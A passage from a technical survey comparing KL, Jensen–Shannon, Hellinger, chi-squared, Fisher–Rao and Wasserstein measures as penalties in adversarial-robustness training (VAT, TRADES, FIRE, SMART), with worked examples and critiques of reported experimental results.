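$$Hd\approx\frac{\nabla D(\xi d)-\nabla D(0)}{\xi}=\frac{\nabla D(\xi d)}{\xi}.$$

Miyato and colleagues set $\xi$ to $10^{-6}$. With one power iteration, each weight update goes as follows:

1. Draw a random direction $d$ of length one for each input.
2. Compute the predictions at $x$ and at $x+\xi d$, and backpropagate the divergence between them to get its gradient $g$ with respect to the perturbation.
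3. Set $\delta=\varepsilon g/\|g\|$.
4. Compute the divergence between the predictions at $x$ and $x+\delta$, and add its gradient with respect to the weights to that of the ordinary loss.

The last step treats $\delta$ as a constant, although it depends on the weights. In their 2015 experiments, Miyato and colleagues found the derivative of $\delta$ with respect to the weights so erratic that ignoring it improved the results. Training with the penalty takes at most three times as much computation as training without it.

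The quadratic approximation gives the same divergence for $\delta$ and $-\delta$. For a two-class logistic regression with weights $(3,4)$, an input classified as the first class with 90% probability, and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the approximation gives 0.0113 in both directions. The exact divergence is 0.0129 towards the decision boundary and 0.0099 away from it. The random starting direction determines which of the two directions VAT uses.

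Miyato and colleagues compared VAT with a version that uses random perturbations instead of searching for them. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels, the test error was 6.67% without either penalty, 6.30% with random perturbations and 5.81% with VAT. With 4,000 labels and a smaller network, it was 18.56% with random perturbations and 14.87% with VAT. The standard deviations over repeated runs were at most 0.3 points, so these differences are reliable. Because the test images were clean, the results show that VAT helps a model generalize but are little evidence of how it performs under attack.

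### Six divergences on one example

VAT uses the KL divergence, but the same algorithm works with any smooth f-divergence. The table compares six divergences on the earlier example, $P=(0.9,\,0.1)$ and $Q=(0.6,\,0.4)$, where $t$ is the ratio $p_k/q_k$.

| Divergence | $f(t)$ | $f''(1)$ | Upper limit | Symmetric | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $t\log t$ | 1 | none | no | 0.226 |
| Reverse KL | $-\log t$ | 1 | none | no | 0.311 |
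| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\big[t\log t-(t+1)\log\tfrac{t+1}{2}\big]$ | ¼ | $\log 2\approx0.693$ | yes | 0.063 |
| Squared Hellinger | $\tfrac12(\sqrt t-1)^2$ | ¼ | 1 | yes | 0.065 |
| Chi-squared | $(t-1)^2$ | 2 | none | no | 0.375 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | undefined | 1 | yes | 0.300 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence from $P$ and $Q$ to the midpoint between them. It stays finite even when one distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that the other allows. In *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling*, Birmpa and Hall (2026) chose it over KL for some of their generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce data that another cannot tell from real data. They found that its symmetry and upper limit tend to make training more stable.

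A softmax classifier never outputs an exact zero, so the KL divergence between two of its predictions is always finite, but it can be large. If a perturbation changes a prediction from $(0.99,\,0.01)$ to $(0.01,\,0.99)$, the KL divergence is 4.50 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.64.

### Why small perturbations look the same to all the smooth ones

The values in the table differ by a factor of up to six, mostly because their scales differ. *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives an expansion that quantifies this difference in scale.

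Let $p$ be the clean prediction and $p+\Delta$ the perturbed one. The ratio for class $k$ is $1+\Delta_k/p_k$. Since $f(1)=0$, expanding $f$ around 1 gives

$$\sum_k p_k f\Big(1+\frac{\Delta_k}{p_k}\Big)\approx f'(1)\sum_k\Delta_k+\frac{f''(1)}{2}\sum_k\frac{\Delta_k^2}{p_k}.$$

Both predictions sum to one, so the changes $\Delta_k$ sum to zero and the first term disappears. For a small perturbation $\Delta\approx J\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ contains the derivatives of the class probabilities with respect to the input. This leaves

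$$D_f\approx\frac{f''(1)}{2}\;\delta^\top J^\top\mathrm{diag}\Big(\frac1p\Big)J\,\delta.$$

The choice of divergence changes only the constant $f''(1)$. The matrix and its dominant eigenvector are the same for every divergence, so when perturbations are small, an adversary that maximizes KL moves the input in the same direction as one that maximizes chi-squared or Jensen–Shannon. Swapping the two predictions also makes no difference at this order.

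For a shift from $(0.9,\,0.1)$ to $(0.89,\,0.11)$, the KL divergence is 0.00053, Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger are both 0.00013, and chi-squared is 0.00102. These values are nearly in the ratio of 4 to 1 to 8 expected from the constants.

This makes many comparisons of divergences hard to interpret. If an experiment gives KL and Jensen–Shannon the same penalty weight, the KL penalty is about four times as strong, and any difference in the results may come from its strength. A fair comparison would tune the weight separately over a wide range, or at least give Jensen–Shannon four times the weight. (Some texts also leave out the factor ½ in squared Hellinger, which doubles it.)

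#### The link to Fisher information

The matrix $J^\top\mathrm{diag}(1/p)J$ is the Fisher information of the predicted label with respect to the input. Fisher information is a standard measure of how sharply a distribution responds to a change in a parameter, which here is the input. Terzi and colleagues derive the corresponding result for a network's internal representation. In a small ball, the worst-case KL divergence is $\varepsilon^2/2$ times the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix, whereas random noise of the same size gives $\varepsilon^2/2$ times the average eigenvalue.

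The average eigenvalue can be much smaller than the maximum. With $K$ classes, at most $K-1$ eigenvalues are nonzero, because the classifier's probabilities can change in only $K-1$ independent ways. With two classes and 3,072 inputs, only one eigenvalue is nonzero, so the average is 1/3,072 of the maximum. Random noise lies almost entirely in directions that do not affect the prediction.

Miyato and colleagues needed only one power iteration, probably because the rank of $H$ is at most one less than the number of classes. With ten classes, one multiplication by $H$ removes every component outside a nine-dimensional space, and with two classes it gives the exact eigenvector.

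### Total variation and larger perturbations

The function that defines total variation has a kink at $t=1$, where the other functions have a smooth minimum, so the expansion does not apply. Total variation equals half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. For small perturbations it therefore grows in proportion to $\delta$ rather than $\delta^2$, and it does not depend on how probable each class was before the change.

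With more than two classes, total variation can therefore favour a different direction from KL. Suppose the clean prediction is $(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.01)$. One perturbation moves 0.004 of probability from the first class to the second, and another moves 0.002 from the first class to the third. Total variation is twice as large for the first perturbation, but KL is nearly twice as large for the second (0.00018 against 0.00010), because 0.002 is a large relative change for a class with probability 0.01.

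The smooth divergences can also rank predictions differently when the perturbation is large. Suppose the adversary starts from the same clean prediction and can reach either $A=(0.45,\,0.54,\,0.01)$ or $B=(0.60,\,0.09,\,0.31)$. The KL divergence from the clean prediction to the perturbed one is 0.46 for $A$ and 0.33 for $B$, so the adversary picks $A$. With the arguments swapped, the values are 0.66 and 0.82, so it picks $B$. KL in the usual order mostly penalizes taking probability away from classes that were likely under the clean prediction, while the reverse order penalizes giving probability to classes that were very unlikely under it.

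Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger divergences have an upper limit. When two predictions barely overlap, both are close to that limit and have little gradient, but KL keeps growing as the overlap shrinks.

### Three divergences on BERT

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the choice of divergence matters in practice. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on question answering, sentiment analysis and textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). During training, they perturbed the vectors that represent the words and penalized the divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions. The table gives the average gain over ordinary training, in percentage points, for perturbations found by a VAT-style search and for random ones.

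| Test data | Search: KL | Search: Hellinger | Search: Jensen–Shannon | Random: KL | Random: Hellinger | Random: Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | +1.4 | +1.6 | +1.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Different topic or style | +1.0 | +1.7 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Written to mislead models | +6.8 | +5.1 | +4.4 | +1.4 | +3.1 | +2.5 |

Some of these gains were large for the time. On the misleading data, the larger standard BERT model, trained without the penalty, scored 6.4 points above the smaller one, and the KL search improved the smaller model by slightly more than that. Cheng and colleagues concluded that symmetric divergences suit ordinary and shifted data, and that KL, which is asymmetric, works better against misleading data.

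The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The tables report one score per method with no standard deviations, but comparing squared Hellinger with Jensen–Shannon gives a rough idea of the noise between runs. The two have the same $f''(1)$ under the definitions above, and the experiments limited the perturbation of each word vector to a length of 0.001. If predictions change little at that radius, the two penalties are nearly identical at equal weight. Their average gains still differ by as much as 1.0 point, which suggests that noise between runs, or the choice of other settings, can produce differences of about that size.

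By that standard, the differences on ordinary data, at most 0.4 points, are not meaningful. On the sentiment test set of 872 sentences, the gap between KL and Jensen–Shannon is about four sentences. The divergences also rank differently depending on the method. On shifted data, Jensen–Shannon has the largest gain with the search and the smallest with random perturbations, and the same is true of KL on misleading data.

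KL's lead on misleading data is larger than 1.0 point, but most of its lead over squared Hellinger comes from one test set, HANS, where the scores are 67.7% and 63.2%. On the other two sets they are within half a point of each other. Penalty strength may also explain part of KL's lead, because Cheng and colleagues chose each weight from 1, 4 and 10, which made the maximum KL penalty four times as strong as the maximum for the others. The gains of 4.4 to 6.8 points over ordinary training are much harder to attribute to noise. A penalty of this kind probably helped, but the divergences cannot be ranked from this experiment.

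### The KL term in TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, the best-known use of the KL penalty in image classification, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a classifier's error under attack into the natural error, which counts inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack, and the boundary error, which counts inputs that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary.

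Reducing one part can increase the other. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between neighbouring intervals of width $\varepsilon$. The correct classifier has no natural error, but an adversary can always push an input into a neighbouring interval, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

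The TRADES objective uses the cross-entropy loss on the clean image as a proxy for the natural error, and adds $\beta$ times the largest KL divergence from the clean prediction to the perturbed one as a proxy for the boundary error. Terzi and colleagues took their objective from TRADES.

This is also nearly the VAT objective, but TRADES searches much more thoroughly for the perturbation. Like VAT, it starts from a small random displacement (Gaussian noise of scale 0.001), then takes ten projected gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, where colour values range from 0 to 1, each step changes every value by 0.007, and the total change to any value is at most 0.031. At that radius the quadratic approximation behind VAT is unreliable, so the order of the two predictions can matter. Zhang and colleagues allow either order, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020)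 writes the term with the perturbed prediction first.

The weight $\beta$ has a large effect. With a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, Zhang and colleagues measured these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Weight of the KL term | Clean images | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

A wider network with a penalty weight of 6 reached 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 56.6% under the 20-step attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% and 47.0% in the same test. Doubling or halving the weight can change accuracy by several points, so a comparison between KL and another measure has to account for it.

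### Fisher–Rao distance in place of KL

Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, replaced the KL term in TRADES with the square of the Fisher–Rao distance, and called the result FIRE. Fisher information measures length for very small changes in a distribution, and the Fisher–Rao distance adds up these lengths along the shortest path between two predictions. For class probabilities it has a closed form:

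$$d(P,Q)=2\arccos\sum_k\sqrt{p_k q_k}.$$

The square roots of a list of probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius one, because their squares sum to one. The angle between two such points is the arccosine of their dot product. In the running example $d=0.726$, and $\tfrac12d^2=0.264$ lies between the KL divergence of 0.226 and the reverse KL divergence of 0.311. These three quantities nearly agree when the probabilities change only slightly.

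The sum in this formula also appears in the squared Hellinger divergence, which equals $1-\cos(d/2)$ and so increases with $d$. An exact adversary would therefore choose the same perturbation for FIRE as for squared Hellinger at any radius. The two differ only in how strongly the weight update responds.

Over five runs on CIFAR-10, FIRE reached 86.0% accuracy on clean images and 51.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.8% and 50.5% for TRADES. The standard deviations under attack were 0.3 to 0.4 points. On CIFAR-100, FIRE led by 1.4 points on clean images and 0.5 points under attack. Picot and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression with two inputs, for which they could plot every achievable combination of clean and attacked accuracy. When they varied the weight, FIRE reached all the best combinations, while TRADES missed some.

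However, FIRE's penalty on CIFAR-10 was stronger than TRADES's. FIRE used a weight of 12 on $d^2$, which for small changes equals a weight of 24 on KL, while TRADES used a weight of 6 on KL. A stronger KL penalty probably would not have reproduced FIRE's result, since it lowers clean accuracy and FIRE's clean accuracy did not fall. But separate TRADES runs in the same paper, with different training settings, scored 84.8% on clean images and 52.1% under AutoAttack. These runs were less accurate than FIRE on clean images but more accurate under attack, so FIRE's advantage over a well-tuned TRADES is uncertain.

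*Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* (2024) has a similar name but uses a different quantity, the Fisher–Rao norm, which measures the complexity of a whole model. The paper adds a regularizer based on this norm to existing adversarial training algorithms, and it still lists TRADES among the prevalent ones.

### KL as a Bregman divergence

KL belongs to another family as well, the Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence takes a convex function $\psi$ and measures the gap at $P$ between $\psi$ and its tangent at $Q$:

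$$\psi(P)-\Big[\psi(Q)+\sum_k(p_k-q_k)\,\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial q_k}(Q)\Big].$$

If $\psi$ is negative Shannon entropy, the gap is the KL divergence. If $\psi$ is the sum of squared probabilities, the gap is the squared error between the two predictions.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, use this view to explain why TRADES can reach higher robustness than standard adversarial training. The latter minimizes the KL divergence from the label to the perturbed prediction. If the label is $(1,0)$, the clean prediction is $(0.9,\,0.1)$ and the perturbed prediction is $(0.6,\,0.4)$, that divergence is 0.51. The divergence from the label to the clean prediction plus the divergence from the clean to the perturbed prediction is $0.105+0.226\approx0.33$. Wu and colleagues conclude that splitting the loss makes it easier to optimize.

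However, a lower loss is not necessarily an easier one, and the comparison holds only at weight 1. At the usual weight of 6, the TRADES loss in this example is 1.46. Wu and colleagues found that robustness stops improving above a weight of about 9, while clean accuracy keeps falling.

They also argue that models with higher entropy are easier to make robust. If a perturbation lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.3, the KL divergence is 0.226 when that probability starts at 0.90 and 0.195 when it starts at 0.81. Adding a reward for high entropy to TRADES improved accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. InfoAT similarly rewards entropy on perturbed images.

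### Squared error in place of KL

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, object to the goal of standard adversarial training, which is to make the prediction at $x+\delta$ match the true class probabilities at $x$. The true probabilities change from point to point, so this goal penalizes even a perfect model. Pang, Lin and colleagues would prefer to compare the prediction at $x+\delta$ with the true probabilities at $x+\delta$, but those are unknown.

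A distance that obeys the triangle inequality avoids this problem. The preferred error is then at most the standard error plus a constant that does not depend on the model, so reducing the standard error reduces an upper bound on the preferred one. KL violates the inequality in the example above, where the direct route of 0.51 is longer than the detour of 0.33. Squared error doesn't obey it either, but its square root does, and Pang and colleagues extend the bound to such cases.

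The table compares several measures used as the loss in standard adversarial training, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It gives the accuracy for each measure at the learning rate that worked best under a 10-step attack.

| Loss | Clean images | 10-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 82.7% | 53.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 81.3% | 51.9% |
| Square root of Jensen–Shannon | 68.5% | 46.5% |
| Twice the total variation | 70.0% | 47.8% |
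| Square of twice the total variation | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| Squared error | 80.6% | 54.6% |

The true distances did badly, and the gradients for two classes show one reason. With total variation, the gradient is nine times as large for an image whose correct class gets 90% probability as for one whose correct class gets 1%. With KL, it is ten times as large for the 1% image. Squared error gives the two images about equal gradients, which may keep a few hopelessly misclassified images from dominating the training.

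The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the same bound covers Jensen–Shannon. But Jensen–Shannon did worse than KL, so the triangle inequality does not explain why squared error did well.

Pang and colleagues then compared KL and squared error under AutoAttack, with five runs of each. In standard adversarial training, squared error raised accuracy under attack from 48.4% to 49.4%, a gain well above the standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 points. In TRADES, it raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5%, but the change in accuracy under attack, from 49.1% to 49.4%, was within the variation between runs.

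Here too the penalty weight was the same for both measures, although one penalizes changes more strongly than the other. For small changes squared error equals $\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta$, the earlier expansion without the factor $1/p$. With two classes it is as strong as KL at a prediction of (½, ½) but only 36% as strong at $(0.9,\,0.1)$. Weakening the penalty alone raises clean accuracy. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, lowering the KL weight from 5 to 3 raised accuracy by 2.1 points on clean images and reduced it by 1.0 under attack. Squared error gained about as much on clean images without losing accuracy under attack, so roughly one point of its advantage may come from the measure itself rather than from a weaker penalty.

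With a larger network and a million generated training images, squared error at weight 6 reached 86.6% accuracy on clean images and 60.8% under AutoAttack. An earlier KL-based model with the same architecture scored 86.0% and 60.7% after twice as many passes through the data. Lowering the squared-error weight to 3 raised clean accuracy to 88.6%, with 60.9% under attack. Most of the improvement over the KL model on clean images therefore came from the lower weight, but the comparison does not include a KL model trained at that weight.

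## Divergences between numerical predictions

For class predictions, the smooth f-divergences have the same worst perturbation only when the perturbation is small. For numerical predictions, they have the same worst perturbation at any size, provided the model outputs a Gaussian whose variance is the same for every input. If the variance can change with the input, the worst perturbation depends on the divergence, and some of the divergences become infinite.

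### Gaussian outputs with the same variance

Suppose a perturbation moves the mean of a Gaussian prediction from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$ and leaves its standard deviation $\sigma$ unchanged. Let $\Delta=|\mu_1-\mu_2|/\sigma$ be the shift in standard deviations. The KL divergence is $\Delta^2/2$. Ali and Silvey pointed out in 1966 that every other f-divergence between two such Gaussians is also an increasing function of $\Delta$. *On the f-divergences between densities of a multivariate location or scale family* (Nielsen and Okamura, 2022) extends the result to other bell-shaped densities, including the heavy-tailed Student and Cauchy distributions. For a model with several outputs, $\Delta$ becomes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the shift relative to the outputs' covariance matrix.

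An exact adversary therefore chooses the same perturbation for every f-divergence, the one that changes the predicted mean most. The approximate searches also find the same perturbation for every f-divergence. Projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the gradient, and VAT rescales the gradient to a fixed length, so neither depends on how steep the divergence is.

The slope affects the weight update. In the table, the slope is the derivative with respect to $\Delta$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

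| Divergence | Formula | Value at Δ = 1 | Value at Δ = 5 | Slope at Δ = 1 | Slope at Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $\Delta^2/2$ | 0.50 | 12.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Squared Hellinger | $1-e^{-\Delta^2/8}$ | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Total variation | $2\Phi(\Delta/2)-1$ | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Chi-squared | $e^{\Delta^2}-1$ | 1.7 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 5.4 | 7.2 × 10¹¹ |

With KL, one input at $\Delta=5$ adds as much to the penalty as 25 inputs at $\Delta=1$. With chi-squared, it adds as much as 42 billion such inputs, so a single input can determine the whole update. Above $\Delta\approx9.4$, the chi-squared value is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. The slope of total variation is 20 times smaller at $\Delta=5$ than at $\Delta=1$, so it has little effect on the inputs where the prediction is least stable.

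Changing the output distribution is another way to reduce the influence of extreme shifts. If the model outputs a Cauchy distribution and $\Delta$ is the shift divided by the distribution's scale, the KL divergence is $\log(1+\Delta^2/4)$. At $\Delta=5$ the divergence is 1.98 and its slope is 0.34.

### Linear models

In linear regression, the VAT penalty of Miyato and colleagues, $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|^2/2\sigma^2$, is the same at every input. It acts like weight decay, and adding unlabelled inputs cannot change it. (The two are not identical. If the weights of a model are the cubes of its parameters, weight decay penalizes the parameters and VAT penalizes the cubes, because VAT depends only on the predictions.)

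For logistic regression, the penalty is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|^2,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. With $\beta=(3,4)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is 0.031 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.0012 at $p=0.99$. Inputs near the decision boundary contribute most of the penalty, so training tends to move the boundary to regions with little data. Unlabelled inputs help because they show where those regions are. Linear regression has no boundary to move.

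A neural network with one Gaussian output lies between these two cases. Its penalty is roughly $\varepsilon^2\|\nabla\mu(x)\|^2/2\sigma^2$, which varies with the input because the network's slope does. The worst direction is the gradient of the predicted mean, and a single power iteration finds it exactly under the quadratic approximation. However, the penalty still favors a flat function around every input, even where the true function is not flat.

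#### Closed-form perturbations for other losses

An adversary that knows the label also has a closed-form solution in linear models. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, derive it for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian, the Poisson for counts and the gamma for positive numbers. The negative log-likelihood of such a distribution is a Bregman divergence plus a constant. For one input, with $\eta=x^\top\beta$, it takes the form

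$$\psi(\eta)-y\,\eta+\text{constant},$$

where $\psi$ is a convex function that depends on the distribution.

A perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$ can move $\eta$ anywhere between $\eta-\varepsilon\|\beta\|$ and $\eta+\varepsilon\|\beta\|$. A convex loss is largest at one end of this interval, so the adversary only has to compute the loss at both ends and keep the larger value. For a Gaussian, this gives the formula of Ribeiro and colleagues for squared error, and the worst perturbation always pushes the prediction away from the label.

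With other distributions, the worst perturbation can move the prediction past the label. In Poisson regression, for example, $\psi(\eta)=e^\eta$ and the predicted count is $e^\eta$. Suppose the model predicts 2.9, the true count is 3 and $\varepsilon\|\beta\|=0.5$. Lowering the prediction to 1.76 increases the loss by 0.36, but raising it to 4.78 increases the loss by 0.38, so the worst perturbation is the one that raises the prediction past the true count.

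Sabanayagam and colleagues used the Gaussian version to train Bayesian linear regression on seven datasets, with standardized inputs and perturbations of length up to 0.1. The loss under attack fell slightly on all seven. The largest drop was from 1.254 to 1.218, on abalone age, and the smallest, from 1.219 to 1.218 on airfoil noise, was well within the variation between runs. On clean data, the loss rose slightly on five datasets and fell slightly on two. Large gains were unlikely because a linear model can only trade a little accuracy for smaller weights. The experiments did not cover the Poisson or gamma cases.

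### When the model also predicts a variance

If a network outputs a variance as well as a mean, the KL divergence from $\mathcal N(\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)$ to $\mathcal N(\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)$ is

$$\log\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}+\frac{\sigma_1^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}-\frac12.$$

This gives the network a way to reduce the penalty without making its mean any more stable. It can claim to be less certain.

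The effect is easiest to calculate when the network learns one $\sigma$ for all inputs. Let $s^2$ be its average squared error on clean data, $c^2$ the average squared change in its prediction under attack, and $\lambda$ the weight of the KL penalty. The value of $\sigma^2$ that minimizes the negative log-likelihood plus the penalty is

$$\sigma^2=s^2+\lambda c^2.$$

If the typical error is 0.1, the typical change is 0.5 and $\lambda=1$, the network learns $\sigma=0.51$, five times too wide for clean inputs. The predicted means are unaffected, because training still minimizes $s^2+\lambda c^2$, as it would with $\sigma$ fixed. So in this simple case the uncertainty estimate is misleading, but the network is no less robust.

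When $\sigma$ depends on the input, the order of the two predictions in the divergence matters. Suppose the clean prediction has $\sigma_1=1$ and the two means are 5 apart. With the clean prediction first, as in VAT, widening the perturbed prediction from $\sigma_2=1$ to $\sigma_2=5.1$ reduces the divergence from 12.5 to 1.63. With the perturbed prediction first, the same widening increases the divergence. TRADES allows either order. Putting the perturbed prediction first removes the easiest way to lower the penalty, although the network can still widen both predictions together.

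The adversary can also change the predicted variance, and f-divergences then no longer all rank perturbations the same way. For example, one perturbation might shift the mean by one standard deviation, while another halves $\sigma$ and leaves the mean alone. With the clean prediction as the first argument, KL is 0.50 for the shift and 0.81 for the narrower prediction, so an adversary that maximizes KL makes the model overconfident. Total variation is 0.38 and 0.32 respectively, so an adversary that maximizes it shifts the mean.

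#### Divergences that become infinite

The chi-squared divergence can be infinite even for ordinary differences in variance. It averages the squared ratio of the first density to the second, and if the second has much thinner tails, that ratio grows too fast for the average to be finite. For Gaussians, this happens once the first variance is at least twice the second. A perturbation that lowers the predicted $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.7 is enough, even though the KL divergence is then only 0.16.

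The Rényi divergence is a related family with an adjustable order $\alpha$:

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\,\mathbb E_Q\!\left[\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Data privacy researchers use it often, and *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2025) gives its value for a Gaussian mechanism, which for two Gaussians of equal variance is $\alpha(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/2\sigma^2$, or $\alpha$ times KL. With unequal variances and an order above 1, it becomes infinite once the first variance is at least $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times the second. This limiting ratio is 2 for $\alpha=2$ and 11 for $\alpha=1.1$, so an order closer to 1 allows a larger difference in variance, but the divergence can still become infinite.

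Estimating an infinite divergence from samples can hide that it is infinite. The average over a finite sample is nearly always finite, so the code returns an ordinary-looking number.

#### The 2-Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance with exponent $p=2$ has a simple closed form for one-dimensional Gaussians:

$$W_2^2=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2.$$

It stays finite for every pair of variances, including zero.

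| Clean prediction | Perturbed prediction | KL | Chi-squared | 2-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean 7, σ = 1 | mean 7.5, σ = 1 | 0.125 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| mean 7, σ = 0.1 | mean 7.5, σ = 0.1 | 12.5 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.5 |
| mean 7, σ = 1 | mean 7, σ = 0.7 | 0.16 | infinite | 0.3 |
| exactly 7 | exactly 7.5 | infinite | infinite | 0.5 |

Widening both predictions equally leaves the Wasserstein distance unchanged, so a network cannot reduce this penalty by predicting a larger $\sigma$ everywhere. However, a shift of 0.5 counts the same whether $\sigma$ is 0.1 or 10. This is reasonable if an error of 0.5 does the same damage in both cases, as with a drug dose. It is less reasonable if the noise in the data varies a lot between inputs, because the adversary may then target predictions that are already too uncertain to trust.

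### Mixtures and binned targets

A single Gaussian cannot describe a prediction with two plausible values, such as the steering angle of a car that could pass an obstacle on either side. A network can instead output a mixture, a weighted sum of several Gaussians. The KL divergence between two mixtures has no closed form, because the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms.

Sampling works better here than it did for the Bayesian models of Arce and colleagues. The network outputs the weights, means and variances of the mixture, so its density can be computed exactly at any point. Averaging the log-ratio of the two densities over draws from the clean prediction gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence. The gradient of this estimate with respect to the perturbation is also unbiased, because the clean prediction stays fixed during the search. Both are noisy, but more draws reduce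 the noise.

A tempting shortcut is to compare the mixtures component by component, which gives an upper bound on the KL divergence. But the order of the components has no meaning. Suppose the clean mixture has equal components at −1 and 1 with $\sigma=0.1$, and the network lists the same two components in the opposite order for the perturbed input. The predictions are identical and the true divergence is zero, but the shortcut returns 200. (The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, one of the kernel-related measures, does have a closed form for mixtures of Gaussians.)

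#### Splitting the target into bins

Another option is to divide the target's range into $K$ bins and train a classifier. Entropy is then at most $\log K$ again, and KL has a closed form. However, both treat the bins as unrelated categories.

Take five neighbouring bins, each one unit wide, and two possible perturbations:

| Prediction | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 | KL from clean | Wasserstein distance from clean |
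|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Perturbation A | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Perturbation B | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 2.0 |

Perturbation A moves half of the probability to the next bin, and perturbation B moves the same half four bins away. Entropy is the same for both, and so is every f-divergence, including KL. Maximizing KL therefore doesn't favor B, although B does far more damage.

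Bin edges also matter, because they act as decision boundaries that the original problem did not have. Suppose the mean of a Gaussian prediction with $\sigma=1$ moves from 7 to 7.5, which gives a KL divergence of 0.125, and we sort the target into two bins. The KL divergence between the binned predictions is 0.079 if the edge is at 7.25, but only 0.003 if it is at 10, so the adversary gains almost nothing from the same shift. Narrow bins bring the divergence back towards 0.125 but leave less data in each bin.

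For ordered bins, the Wasserstein distance with $p=1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two cumulative distributions, multiplied by the bin width. For perturbation B, the cumulative probabilities differ by 0.5 at each of four edges, which gives the 2.0 in the table. The distance is easy to compute because it needs no search over ways to move the mass, so a binned model can keep its softmax output and still use a measure that depends on distance.

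### Squared differences in practice

Much of the practical work avoids these choices by comparing two point predictions with a squared difference. In *SMART*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned language models on classification and regression tasks. Like Cheng and colleagues, they perturbed the vectors that represent the words and penalized the change in the output. They measured this change with $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2$ for regression and with the symmetrized KL divergence, the sum of KL in both orders, for classification.

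For Gaussians with $\sigma=1$, the symmetrized KL divergence penalty and the squared 2-Wasserstein distance penalty both equal $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2$. If the main loss is also squared error, changing the units of the target rescales the loss and the penalty equally, so the balance between them stays the same.

The regression task in these experiments was STS-B, in which a model scores how similar two sentences are. It has about 7,000 training pairs. With BERT, the correlation between predicted and human scores rose from 89.2 to 90.0, where 100 is perfect. With the larger RoBERTa model, it rose from 92.4 to 92.8. The gain was much larger on RTE, a small textual-entailment task, where BERT's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2%.

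These gains cannot be credited to the penalty alone, because SMART also contains a term that keeps the model close to its own earlier versions. When Jiang and colleagues removed the adversarial penalty and kept this term, accuracy on RTE fell only from 71.2% to 70.8%. They ran this comparison on five classification tasks but not on STS-B, so the contribution of the squared-difference penalty in regression is unknown.

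#### VAT with unlabelled data

Jean, Xie and Ermon (2018), in *Semi-supervised Deep Kernel Learning*, tested VAT with few labels and many unlabelled inputs, the setting where it had done well for classification. They adapted it to regression by giving the network a Gaussian output with fixed variance, and used one power iteration to find each perturbation. The eight datasets ranged from 3,325 to about two million examples and covered topics such as household electricity use and the severity of Parkinson's disease.

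VAT did much worse than deep kernel learning (a neural network feeding a Gaussian process) trained only on the labelled data. Its median error across the eight datasets was 48% higher with 100 labels and 74% higher with 300. On the electricity data with 100 labels, its error was about six times as large. VAT did better only on a dataset about blog posts, by 2% with 100 labels and 9% with 300.

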